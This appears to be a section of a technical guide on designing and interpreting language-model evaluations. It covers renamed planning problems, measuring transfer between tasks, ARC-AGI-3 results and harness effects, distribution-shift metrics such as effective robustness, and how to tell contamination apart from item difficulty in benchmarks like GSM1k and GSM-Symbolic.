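Obadinma and Zhu reply that tests with ordinary names can't distinguish a planner that tracks the state from one that relies on word associations, since both do well. They also point out that real systems often use arbitrary names, such as auto-generated identifiers in business software. This is a good reason to test renamed problems, but it doesn't show what a low score means.

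Experiments on people suggest that disguised problems are harder to read, but that this need not affect accuracy much. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (Nguyen, 2026), students predicted the output of short programs and were generally slower when the code was disguised. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) gave the same programs to small language models. The table shows accuracy for the students and the two best models.

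| | Original names | Meaningless names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |

Meaningless names hardly affected either model, but misleading ones lowered each model's score by 10 to 12 points. Unfamiliarity alone can't explain that drop, because the meaningless names were unfamiliar too. The models evidently relied on what the names meant, even when those meanings were wrong. Testing both kinds of name is therefore an easy way to separate the effect of losing a helpful cue from the effect of adding a false one. The result may not apply to planning, because the programs kept their ordinary keywords, while full renaming leaves a planning problem with almost no familiar words.

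If renaming mainly slows people down, a model should also have room to reason for longer. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially longer reasoning traces for disguised problems, so a tight token limit could make a model fail to plan only because it needed more tokens to interpret the problem. Debnath and colleagues told Qwen to return only its final actions, which left it no room to write down what the new names meant. Their result may therefore overstate how much renaming would hurt the performance of a model that can reason in writing.

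Comprehension questions directly test whether a model has understood a task's rules. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) introduced them for tasks with altered rules, such as arithmetic in base 9. Before drawing conclusions from a failed sum, the researchers asked the model which integer follows a given number. The integer after 18 is 19 in base 10 but 20 in base 9, so the answer shows whether the model has understood the new rule. For the renamed blocks, the experimenter could ask what must be true before "dax a" and what is true after it.

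In *ICLWorld*, agents answered questions about the rule before they acted. In 53% to 69% of cases, they identified the rule but failed to carry it out. They rarely succeeded after a wrong answer (6% of cases or fewer). Most of the failures therefore occurred even though the agent understood the rule.

Obadinma and Zhu also asked models to translate the searched names back into ordinary words and then plan with the translations. The success rate of o4-mini rose from 60% to 98% in Go To Object and from 40% to 64% in Blocksworld, where a judge model found that only about half of the translated names had the right meaning. The models could often work out what the names meant but didn't make full use of this while planning. Translation also brings back the helpful words, so the higher scores don't show that the models can plan without them.

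A better comparison keeps the strange names and removes the search. The experimenter gives the model a finished plan in the renamed problem and asks whether it is valid. This requires reading the same rules and tracking the same state, but not finding a plan. The part of the drop that is specific to planning is then

(planning score, original − renamed) − (checking score, original − renamed)

Suppose renaming lowers a model's accuracy from 80% to 50% on planning and from 85% to 80% on checking. Difficulty with reading and tracking would then account for about 5 of the 30 points lost on planning. If checking accuracy also fell by 30 points, the experiment would give no reason to attribute the drop to planning. The two tasks should start from similar scores, because a very easy checking task could hide a reading problem.

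## Testing transfer from one task to another

Renaming changes only a problem's wording. A transfer experiment changes the problem itself and measures how much a model's earlier training still helps. Researchers use the word "transfer" for changes of very different sizes:

| Kind of transfer | What is new in the test | Example for a model trained on small Blocksworld problems |
|---|---|---|
| To new instances | The starting state and the goal | Other arrangements of the same number of blocks |
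| To longer instances | The size of the problem as well | Three times as many blocks |
| To new domains | The actions and facts, though not the logic of preconditions and effects | Loading lorries |
| To unfamiliar tasks | The format, the rules and often the goal | A game without instructions |

Success on new instances of a task is the weakest evidence of a general ability, because a model can adapt plans it remembers. The star-graph models trained on five steps transferred to longer instances, of up to eight steps. A new PDDL domain is a harder test, but the prompt still contains every rule the model needs. In an unfamiliar task, the model may also have to discover the rules.

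To test whether training on task A improves performance on task B, an experimenter makes several copies of one model. One copy trains on A, another trains on B, and a third gets no further training. The experimenter then tests all three on B. The two tasks could be block stacking and lorry loading, or two theory-of-mind benchmarks. If S_A, S_B and S_0 are the three scores, then

transfer = (S_A − S_0) / (S_B − S_0)

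Suppose the untrained copy solves 20% of the lorry problems, the copy trained on blocks 35%, and the copy trained on lorries 80%. Training on blocks then gives a quarter of the benefit of training on lorries. The experimenter needs the untrained copy to tell whether training contributed to the 35%, and the copy trained on lorries because a low score could otherwise mean that the model can't learn the task.

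The experimenter should train a fourth copy on unrelated material with the same answer format, since training may teach a model only to put its answer where the grading program reads it. They should also repeat each training run, because two runs on the same data can produce quite different models.

### From ten planning domains to two new ones

Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-1.7B, to write plans. They generated 40,000 examples from ten domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition and set aside a fifth for validation. Each example contained a domain, a problem and a plan that the validator VAL had accepted. After three passes through the data, the model produced valid plans for 82.9% of 1,000 new problems from the same domains, but for none of 500 problems from two other domains,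 Rover and Briefcase.

Bad luck can't explain a score of 0 out of 500, since the upper limit of the Wilson interval is 0.8%. But for a claim about new domains, the sample size is the number of domains, which was only two.

Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024) had found much the same in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, with a 7-billion-parameter model and eight domains described in English. They also recorded how often a plan contained only legal actions, whether or not it reached the goal.

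| Test problems | Valid plans | Plans with only legal actions |
|---|---|---|
| Same lengths as in training (3 to 16 actions) | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Longer (17 to 32 actions) | 34.8% | 42.3% |
| Two unseen domains | 0% | 20.1% |
| Two training domains with disguised names | 0% | 0% |

The model failed in the unseen domains partly because it had trouble reading the rules. When the researchers shuffled the order of the rules and facts in the training prompts, the share of legal plans in those domains rose to 75.5%. When they also trained the model to write out each action's preconditions and effects, the share rose to 100%, but the model still reached none of the goals. Belcamino and colleagues saw the same behaviour in their unseen domains, where illegal actions were fairly rare but the model went in loops or wandered. Both models had therefore transferred some knowledge of how actions work,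 but not the ability to choose actions that lead to a goal.

Failures on the longer problems could come from the longer answers or from the additional tracking of the state that these problems require. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn gave the model the first 15 correct actions, so the rest of the plan was no longer than the plans it had trained on. The version that wrote out its goals and states then improved from 23.8% to 54.2%. Length alone evidently caused some of the failures, but the model still had to work out the state after those 15 actions.

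Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, studied mathematically when a transformer (the type of network behind these models) can learn to check plans longer than those in its training data. It can do so if every effect of an action really changes the state. Suppose a player may put a red ball in a bag only when the bag has none, and take one out only when it has one. The model can then tell whether the bag holds a red ball by counting, which transformers can do at any length:

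start (0 or 1) + times added − times removed

If the player may also "add" red when it is already in the bag, subtracting removes from adds gives 1 after the sequence add, add, remove, even though the bag is empty. The model then has to find the last relevant action instead. Sarrof and colleagues prove that some domains of this kind fall outside the class of problems for which they expect transformers to handle longer sequences.

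The version of Blocksworld described earlier meets the counting condition. But Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn found that the share of valid plans in Blocksworld fell from 98.5% to 13.5% on longer problems. The two results are compatible because the proof concerns checking plans, which is easier than finding them, and assumes an idealised form of training.

### Three changes to the training

Belcamino and colleagues trained three more versions of their model to find out what it had learned.

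For one version, they replaced every name with an arbitrary symbol and chose new symbols for each problem, so the same symbol could mean "stack" in one problem and "drive" in the next. The chance that a training example had new names rose steadily from 0 to 1.

For another, they kept the names but removed timestamps, brackets and the end marker from the plans. The step "00100: (move truck1 depot1 depot2)" became "move truck1 depot1 depot2", and a program restored the missing parts before validation.

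The last version used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. It started from a model that had already been trained for one pass through the compact plans. The reward depended on VAL's result: 1 for a valid plan, 0.1 for a legal plan that missed the goal, −0.1 for a plan with an illegal action, and 0 for an unreadable plan.

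| Version | Ten training domains | Blocksworld | Maintenance | Two unseen domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.9% | 90% | 98% | 0% |
| Arbitrary names | 71.4% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Compact plans | 72.2% | 4% | 99% | 0% |
| Reward from VAL | 78.1% | 92% | 98% | 0% |

The results for single domains make Belcamino and colleagues' conclusion from the lower averages, that the model depended heavily on names and formatting, less convincing. Arbitrary names lowered the average only from 81.2% to 79.3% when Maintenance is excluded, and compact plans lowered it only from 82.1% to 79.8% when Blocksworld is excluded. The original model's own Blocksworld score went from 96% to 50% and back to 90% over its three passes, so the fall to 4% may reflect unstable training more than the missing brackets. The researchers trained each version only once, so we can't tell which mattered more.

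The model trained with new names in every problem couldn't rely on what the names meant, but it still scored zero in both unseen domains. It may have learned to recognise the ten training domains by their structure. Reinforcement learning, which removed the incentive to copy a reference plan, didn't help in the unseen domains either.

The study did not report scores on Rover and Briefcase for an untrained model or for one trained on those domains. Scores from a model trained on them matter because some domains were too hard for this model even with training. In Satellite, the original version reached only 16%. If Rover is equally hard, a low score there would be weak evidence about transfer.

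Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn had more success with reinforcement learning, which raised the share of valid plans in unseen domains from 0% to 12.5%. Their model was larger, and they gave partial credit for matching a stretch of a reference plan. They also trained it on a tenth of the longer problems, so its gain on the rest (from 34.8% to 41.5%) no longer purely tests transfer to longer problems. The 12.5% is an average over two domains, and one could account for all of it.

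These small models had learned to write plans from examples. We can infer little from them about frontier reasoning models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved most of Corrêa and colleagues' disguised problems without fine-tuning by the researchers. But nobody outside Google knows how many planning problems Gemini had trained on, so we can't use its score to measure transfer between domains.

### Reinforcement learning in mathematics and code

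Developers use reinforcement learning mostly where a program can check the answers, so it matters whether the gains carry over to other kinds of reasoning. Several experiments suggest that they do, at least between mathematics and programming. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) reports that training on mathematics improved programming and that training on programming improved competition mathematics.

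*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared four training runs that differed in their prompts and in how they rewarded answers. All four scored higher than the original model on every mathematics and programming test, by similar amounts. Scores on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 71.6% to between 77.6% and 81.0%. Scores on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 58.5% to between 78.0% and 84.2%. Training on mathematics had a small advantage only on the hardest competition problems.

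Learning the answer format can make gains from transfer look larger than they are. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of automatically generated reasoning tasks, a correct format earned a reward of 0.2 and a correct answer 1.0, and rewards jumped early as the models learned the format. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on games improved by 21.8% on algebra and 13.1% on a category called cognition. The paper suggests that skill at satisfying constraints carried over. However, the model remained poor at the games, so better formatting or some general effect of the training seems at least as likely an explanation.

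*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) shows how to separate transferred reasoning from improved answer formatting. The researchers trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 0.13 to 0.65, but imitation alone had already raised it to 0.55. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the original model already formatted its answers correctly and scored 0.83. Imitation left it at 0.82, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.88. That five-point gain is a better estimate of transferred reasoning than the 52-point gain on MATH-500, though it is still transfer within mathematics. *Where and What to Reward?* made a similar check by sorting the errors on MATH-500. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20%, while correct answers in the wrong format started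 at only 1.8%.

In other experiments, transfer depended on the pair of tasks. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics improved puzzle solving but often made programming worse. Training on code helped an instruction-trained model on most other tests but had different effects on a base model (one without instruction training). *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that training in other domains improved performance in mathematics, programming and science but helped little with logic, simulation and questions about tables.

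The paper's explanation is that models had already read a great deal of mathematics, code and science, and reinforcement learning of almost any kind brings that knowledge out. It cites earlier work in which even spurious rewards improved mathematical reasoning. If this is right, some of the reported transfer isn't transfer in the strict sense, because the model learned nothing on task A that it then used on task B. It would also explain why the choice of prompts made so little difference in *Where and What to Reward?*

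To test whether learning to solve task A caused a model's improvement on task B, an experimenter can train another copy of the model on A with random rewards. If that copy improves as much on B as the copy trained with correct rewards, learning to solve A was not the cause. Comparing several training domains also helps. *GlyphBench* (2026), a collection of text-based games for training models, sets up such a comparison. Its baseline models train on 100 mathematics problems or 100 programming problems with the same learning method, and all the trained models then take the same external reasoning test.

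### Why correlated scores are not enough

Models that do well in mathematics often do well in planning too, but this correlation could arise without any transfer from one to the other. Larger models tend to be better at many tasks, and a developer may add training data for both mathematics and planning in the same year.

Suppose three models of increasing size score 20%, 50% and 80% on block stacking and 25%, 55% and 85% on lorry loading, so the two sets of scores are perfectly correlated. An experimenter then trains the smallest model on block stacking until it scores 80%, but its lorry-loading score stays at 25%. Size had raised both scores, and learning to stack blocks did not improve lorry loading. Adjusting the correlation for size would not fully solve the problem, because the models may also differ in their training data.

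A lack of correlation between mathematics and planning scores doesn't rule out transfer either. If every model in a comparison had the same amount of mathematics training, that training could have helped them all with planning without making the two scores correlate. Only an experiment that varies the training can show whether it helped.

### Invented tasks for closed models

Outsiders usually can't run this experiment on closed models, but they can invent a task that did not exist when the model was trained. If the model succeeds, that shows something it learned elsewhere was useful, but doesn't identify what it was.

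The best-known recent example is *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of small video games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover both by acting. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to avoid similarities with existing games. They also checked that the games differed from one another: two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

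The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline. If people needed h actions for a level and the model needed a, it earns

min(1.15, h/a)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as people earns 25%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. People therefore solved every game it kept, but a typical person might not be able to solve all of them. The human baseline for each level comes only from people who completed that level.

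At launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok-4.20 0.10%. A model that finished only the easy first level of every five-level game, but did so as efficiently as people, would have scored 6.7%. The squared formula was therefore not the main reason for the low scores. The foundation stopped a model after five times the human number of actions, so even the slowest success earned 4% for that level.

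### What the setup contributes

Scores rose quickly over the rest of the year, but they also depended heavily on what the software around the model kept between moves. In July, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI ran its model with two settings that the foundation had not used. One preserved the model's reasoning between moves, and the other summarised older material when the conversation got too long. The score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%.

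By September, the ARC Prize Foundation was reporting results from two setups, which it describes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard setup carries forward only the notes a model writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses the developer's summarisation method. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results the foundation published in December.

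| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The adapted setup contains no hints about the games, and it stops the model from losing its own work. The adapted score therefore seems the better measure of whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game. The standard score also tests how well the model takes notes, and it is more useful for comparing companies' models under equal conditions. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning effort needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

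When a model uses software that contains a strategy for the games, a high score partly reflects what the software's builders knew. For the launch report, researchers who had seen three of the public games built a harness around Claude Opus 4.6. It raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. François Chollet, who co-founded the prize, accepts the use of general settings available to every customer, but not software made for the benchmark.

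### How long a task stays unfamiliar

Developers can train for a published benchmark even when its test items stay secret. The foundation suspects that this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, which used static puzzles on coloured grids, with each colour encoded as a number. In one test, the prompt gave Gemini 3 only the numbers, yet its reasoning trace referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which is the correct code. The model had evidently seen such puzzles before. A developer could also use a model to generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train on the reasoning that led to correct ones.

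The ARC Prize Foundation published only 25 of the 135 games in *ARC-AGI-3* and deliberately made the private games different from the public ones. Keeping games private doesn't hide their format, which became partly public in July 2025 with a preview of three games.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes evidence that the format matters. Claude Opus 5 was the first leading model whose development continued after the full launch, and in July it nearly quadrupled the previous record on the standard setup. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, it improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this consistent with training on similar games, though the test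 can't show what training data Anthropic used.

Four months after its launch, *ARC-AGI-3* may already have been closer to a new domain in a known format than to an unfamiliar task. The later scores still show that models can work out games they have not seen, but they are weaker evidence about tasks of a completely new kind. To estimate how much familiarity contributes, an experimenter can invent a second set of games in a different format and test an older and a newer model on both sets. If the newer model scores 40 points higher than the older one on the published format but only 15 points higher on the new format, up to 25 points may come from familiarity. The two sets need to be about equally hard for the older model, and neither model should score close to 0% or 100% on either set.

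## Measuring robustness to a change in the data

Inventing a new kind of game changes almost everything about a task at once. Most changes that occur while a model is in use are smaller. Users phrase their questions differently, facts go out of date, and some requests become more common. An experimenter has to specify what has changed before measuring a model's robustness to such a distribution shift.

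### Three kinds of change

Let x be an input, such as a question, and y its correct answer. The probability of meeting a particular pair is

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x)

Here p(x) describes how often each input occurs, and p(y | x) describes which answers are correct for it.

In an input shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same. Suppose a bank trains a model on formal letters and then uses it to answer text messages. "Where is my new card?" and "wheres my card" should get the same answer, but the second wording was rare in the training data. Renaming the objects in a planning problem is also an input shift.

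The relation between input and answer, p(y | x), can also change. After an election, the question "Who is the prime minister?" may have a new correct answer. Whether this counts as a change in p(y | x) depends on what the experimenter treats as the input. If every prompt includes the date, the input is different after the election, and the relation has not changed.

A change in the frequency of answers is easier to see when the joint distribution is split the other way:

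p(x, y) = p(y) p(x | y)

Under label shift, p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same. Suppose a model correctly labels 90% of spam and 90% of genuine emails. If half of the test messages are spam, 90% of the messages it flags are spam. In an inbox with 2% spam, only about 16% of the messages it flags are spam. Accuracy is 90% in both cases, so measuring accuracy alone would miss this drop in precision.

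### Measuring the loss

Let a be a model's accuracy on the original test and a′ its accuracy after the shift. The simplest measures are

absolute drop = a − a′

relative drop = (a − a′) / a

The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the plain difference in scores among the standard metrics. The relative drop can mislead on multiple-choice tests. A fall from 40% to 30% is a relative drop of 25%, but if guessing would score 25%, the model's advantage over guessing has shrunk by two thirds, from 15 points to 5.

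Neither measure takes account of how much other models lose. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced effective robustness for this purpose. They tested 204 image-recognition models, of which 78 had standard training. Among these 78, accuracy on the original photographs almost perfectly predicted accuracy on a newly collected set. A model's effective robustness is its accuracy beyond that prediction:

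effective robustness = a′ − β(a)

The function β comes from a straight line through the reference models' scores, fitted in log-odds:

log( β / (1 − β) ) = k + d × log( a / (1 − a) )

In an invented example, k = −0.6 and d = 1.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 90% | 60% |
| After the shift | 80% | 52% |
| Absolute drop | 10 points | 8 points |
| Relative drop | 11% | 13% |
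| Predicted accuracy after the shift | 83% | 45% |
| Effective robustness | −3 points | +7 points |

A is more robust by relative drop, but B is more robust by absolute drop and effective robustness. Reference models that start at 90% lose about 7 points, while those that start at 60% lose about 15, so A lost more than expected and B lost much less than expected. A is still the better choice for someone who only wants the most correct answers after the shift.

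A training method can also raise effective robustness without making a model more useful, so Taori and colleagues also compare accuracy after the shift with and without the method. On one video test, networks trained on images altered to fool them scored an average of 6.7 points above the prediction. But for one common type of network, this training lowered accuracy after the shift by an average of 8.5 points.

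### From images to language models

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to over 350 language models. The original test was SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and the shifted tests were 15 other question sets on subjects such as news, films and medicine. Among fully fine-tuned models, neither size nor architecture made much difference to effective robustness. Models that were not fine-tuned scored well above the line, whether or not the prompt included a few examples. Raising the number of fine-tuning examples from 16 to 1,024 lowered the effective robustness of GPT models.

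The best fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best model that learned from examples in its prompt, but the two scored about the same on the other tests. The prompted model's higher effective robustness therefore reflects its lower score on SQuAD. Later work reviewed in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) similarly found that specialised models beat general ones on familiar data but lost that advantage on unfamiliar data.

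This is a problem for the measure because SQuAD is the training distribution only for models fine-tuned on it. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and Balashankar (2023) therefore predict accuracy after the shift from several original tests, chosen to cover the training data of all the models compared. Image models trained on captioned web pictures had seemed very robust, but seemed less so when measured this way.

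In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied how a language model's loss (its average error in predicting tokens) on one data set relates to its loss on another. The training data determined the trend, while model size and even large differences in architecture had little effect. A line fitted to models trained on one kind of data may therefore be the wrong baseline for a model trained on another kind.

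### When the training data are unknown

The companies behind most leading models do not disclose their training data, so an outsider can't calculate how much a test differs from it. The experimenter can only specify a shift from a reference test. An outsider can therefore support the claim that accuracy fell by 6 points between two sets of problems, but usually not the claim that the model fails outside its training distribution.

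Even a well-measured drop has more than one possible explanation. Apart from sampling error,

original score − new score = m + h

where m is the number of points the model gained from having seen the original items or close copies, and h is the number it loses because the new items are harder. One difference can't determine two unknowns. The experimenter needs separate evidence about h, for example from people or from models that could not have seen either set.

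| Design | What suggests contamination | How difficulty can imitate it |
|---|---|---|
| Newly written parallel items | A lower score on the new items | The writers made them harder |
| Templates with changed values | A lower score with new names and numbers | The new numbers make the arithmetic harder |
| Items dated after training | A drop at the date when the training data end | Recent items are harder or cover less familiar subjects |
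| Changed prompt formats | A higher score with the published wording than with equivalent ones | The new format is harder to read or to grade |

### Newly written parallel items

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, made GSM1k, a new counterpart to the grade-school problems of GSM8K. Human writers saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones with a set number of steps. Other people solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the answers differed. They then removed problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 remained.

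The researchers compared the difficulty of the two sets in three ways. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. Two models trained only on data from before GSM8K existed did about equally well on both sets. None of these checks is very sensitive. Fourteen people are too few to rule out a 10% difference in solving speed, and the older of the two models, GPT-2, can solve hardly any of these problems.

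The pattern across models is better evidence. The worst models scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k. The leading models of the time did about equally well on both. If the new problems were simply harder, other models with similar GSM8K scores should have lost as much as Phi and Mistral did.

Zhang and colleagues also computed the probability that each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test. A model that has memorised a text assigns it an unusually high probability. Models that assigned the test a higher probability tended to have larger drops, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. A difference in difficulty would not produce this relationship by itself.

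Phi-2 lost 6 points on the new problems but still solved more than half of them, so a contaminated model can do more than recite. A model may also have seen the test and show no drop. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting, and it seems unlikely that the company removed the test from that model's data alone. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that a strong enough model no longer benefits from having seen the answers. In the formula, m can be zero even when the test is in the training data.

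### Templates with changed values

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with variables for the names and numbers. A program generated 50 variants from each template, checking conditions such as whether the answer was a whole number. Among the 25 models tested, Gemma2-9b's accuracy fell from 87% on the originals to 79.1% on the variants, and Phi-3.5-mini's fell from 88% to 82.1%. GPT-4o's barely changed (95% to 94.9%). Changing only the names lowered accuracy less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically.

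Scores fell for 22 of the 25 models in the full results, but those results contain apparent errors. In five cases, a base model and its instruction-trained version have exactly the same GSM-Symbolic score and standard deviation. The largest reported drop, from 50% to 25.6% for Gemma-7b, comes from one of these pairs and is probably a mistake.

The new numbers also tended to be larger. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, examined the template that Mirzadeh and colleagues used as their example. The original problem has 62 toys, of which 14 are bouncy balls. The template allows 100 to 500 toys and 85 to 200 balls, so it can't generate the original problem. From a separate test of addition, they estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the arithmetic right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% of the time with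 numbers like the original's. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's total drop in accuracy of 5.9 points, though it comes from a single template.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the models. They measured the size of the numbers in a problem as

γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

where the sum covers every whole number written in digits. The toy problem states 62, 31, 8 and 9, which gives γ = 5.1. A variant with 210, 45, 32 and 28 has γ = 6.9. Across the data set, the numbers in the variants were significantly larger than in the originals.

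When the researchers fitted a mixed model to each language model's results, only 8 of the 20 language models showed a significant change. After they added γ to the mixed model, the change was no longer significant for 4 of those 8.

These results weaken the claim in the 2024 paper but don't show that the other 12 models were robust. Showing that would require an equivalence margin. With only 100 original problems, the experiment could easily miss a real drop of 5 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues found most drops significant because their test treated each model's score on the 100 originals as exact. They accept that the results are not significant if the test treats that score as uncertain too.

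Długosz and colleagues then gave the eight affected models four other prompts. Two asked for a short program that a computer then ran, so the model didn't have to do the arithmetic. Phi-2's drop disappeared only with those two prompts, which suggests that calculation was the problem. Gemma-2b's drop disappeared when the prompt asked the model to list the quantities first, which suggests trouble keeping track of them. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral were the only models for which the researchers found no explanation other than learned patterns. All the models had fewer than 30 billion parameters and are now old.

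### Irrelevant facts that may be relevant

The most widely quoted result in the 2024 paper came from a second test, GSM-NoOp, which added a supposedly irrelevant statement to each problem. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis over three days, and the added statement is that five of them are smaller than average. Many models subtracted those five from the total. GPT-4o scored 63.1% on this test and o1-preview scored 77.4%.

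*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* reports a March 2026 rerun with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original items were not public, so Opus wrote 945 new ones, and the drop reappeared. GPT-5.5 then judged that the added statement could not reasonably affect the answer in only 117 of them. On those 117, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero.

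The original study included GPT-4o, so progress since 2024 can't be the whole explanation. Many of the statements were probably ambiguous. For example, a reader told that last season's bags held 8 kilograms may reasonably wonder which weight to use. In such cases the experimenter meant to change only the input but also changed which answer is reasonable, without changing the answer key.

The rerun also has weaknesses. The two models that audited the items often disagreed (Opus kept 36% and GPT-5.5 only 12%), and 117 items are too few to rule out a drop of 3 or 4 points. But it would be wrong to cite the 2024 scores as evidence that current models can't ignore irrelevant facts.

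### Items dated after training

A model can't have memorised a problem written after its training data were collected. An experimenter can therefore sort items by date and compare accuracy before and after the training cutoff. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites two benchmarks that use fresh material, LiveBench and AntiLeak-Bench. AntiLeak-Bench builds questions automatically from updated facts about the world. If a question relies on a new fact, the prompt has to supply it, since otherwise the test measures whether the model knows the fact.

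A second model with a later cutoff can help separate the effect of contamination from that of difficulty. Suppose one model's training data end in January and another's in July. On problems from the autumn before, they score 80% and 82%. On problems from the following spring, they score 65% and 77%. The spring problems could have been in the second model's training data, so its 5-point drop estimates the effect of the difference in difficulty. The first model drops 15 points, and the other 10 points are the estimated effect of exposure. This assumes that harder problems lower both models' scores equally and that old and new problems were equally likely to enter the second model's training data.

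Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied how time affects inputs rather than contamination. They used a million prompts that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. Because they chose the fine-tuning data, they could measure the shift directly with MAUVE, which scores the overlap between two collections of text, with values near 0 meaning a large shift. The average score was 0.54 between prompts from different periods and 0.05 between prompts from different places.

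They then fine-tuned three small models on prompts from one period, group of users or place, and tested them on prompts from another. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on prompts that matched the test. In one case, a model trained on the earliest prompts lost 53% of the comparisons on prompts from four months later and tied 15%. Two equally good models with as many ties would each lose about 42%, so the disadvantage was modest. Across all settings, the models lost an average of 73% of comparisons.

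Seegmiller and Preum call this a large drop in performance, but a loss rate doesn't measure accuracy. A judge that slightly prefers one style could choose it almost every time, even if both answers are correct. The study shows that prompts change and that training on matching data helps, but it doesn't measure how many more mistakes a user would see.

### Changed prompt formats

The fourth design keeps the problem but changes how the prompt presents it. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), new symbols for the answer options lowered accuracy on MMLU from 65% to 60%. On other tasks, rewording or lengthening the prompt lowered accuracy by 1 to 27 points.

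In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that this sensitivity disappears as models master a task. They tested nine models on 100 items from each of six data sets, using 24 versions of every prompt. The versions differed in wording, worked examples, temperature and added noise. An item counted as consistent only if all 24 answers agreed. Average accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency. On film reviews, where the models were right 95% to 97% of the time, 81% to 94% of items were consistent.

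Chance alone would not produce such consistency. If the answers were independent, a model with 96% accuracy would get all 24 right on only 38% of items. Real errors are not independent, because some items are harder than others. Part of the correlation is also arithmetic, since a model that is almost always right has little room to be inconsistent.

One result from Ashury-Tahan and colleagues is a good reason to keep measuring robustness, although they conclude that researchers may need to measure it less. On a test of yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b was consistent on 78% of items and gpt-oss-20b on 56%, a difference that accuracy alone would not have shown, because the two models were only one point apart.

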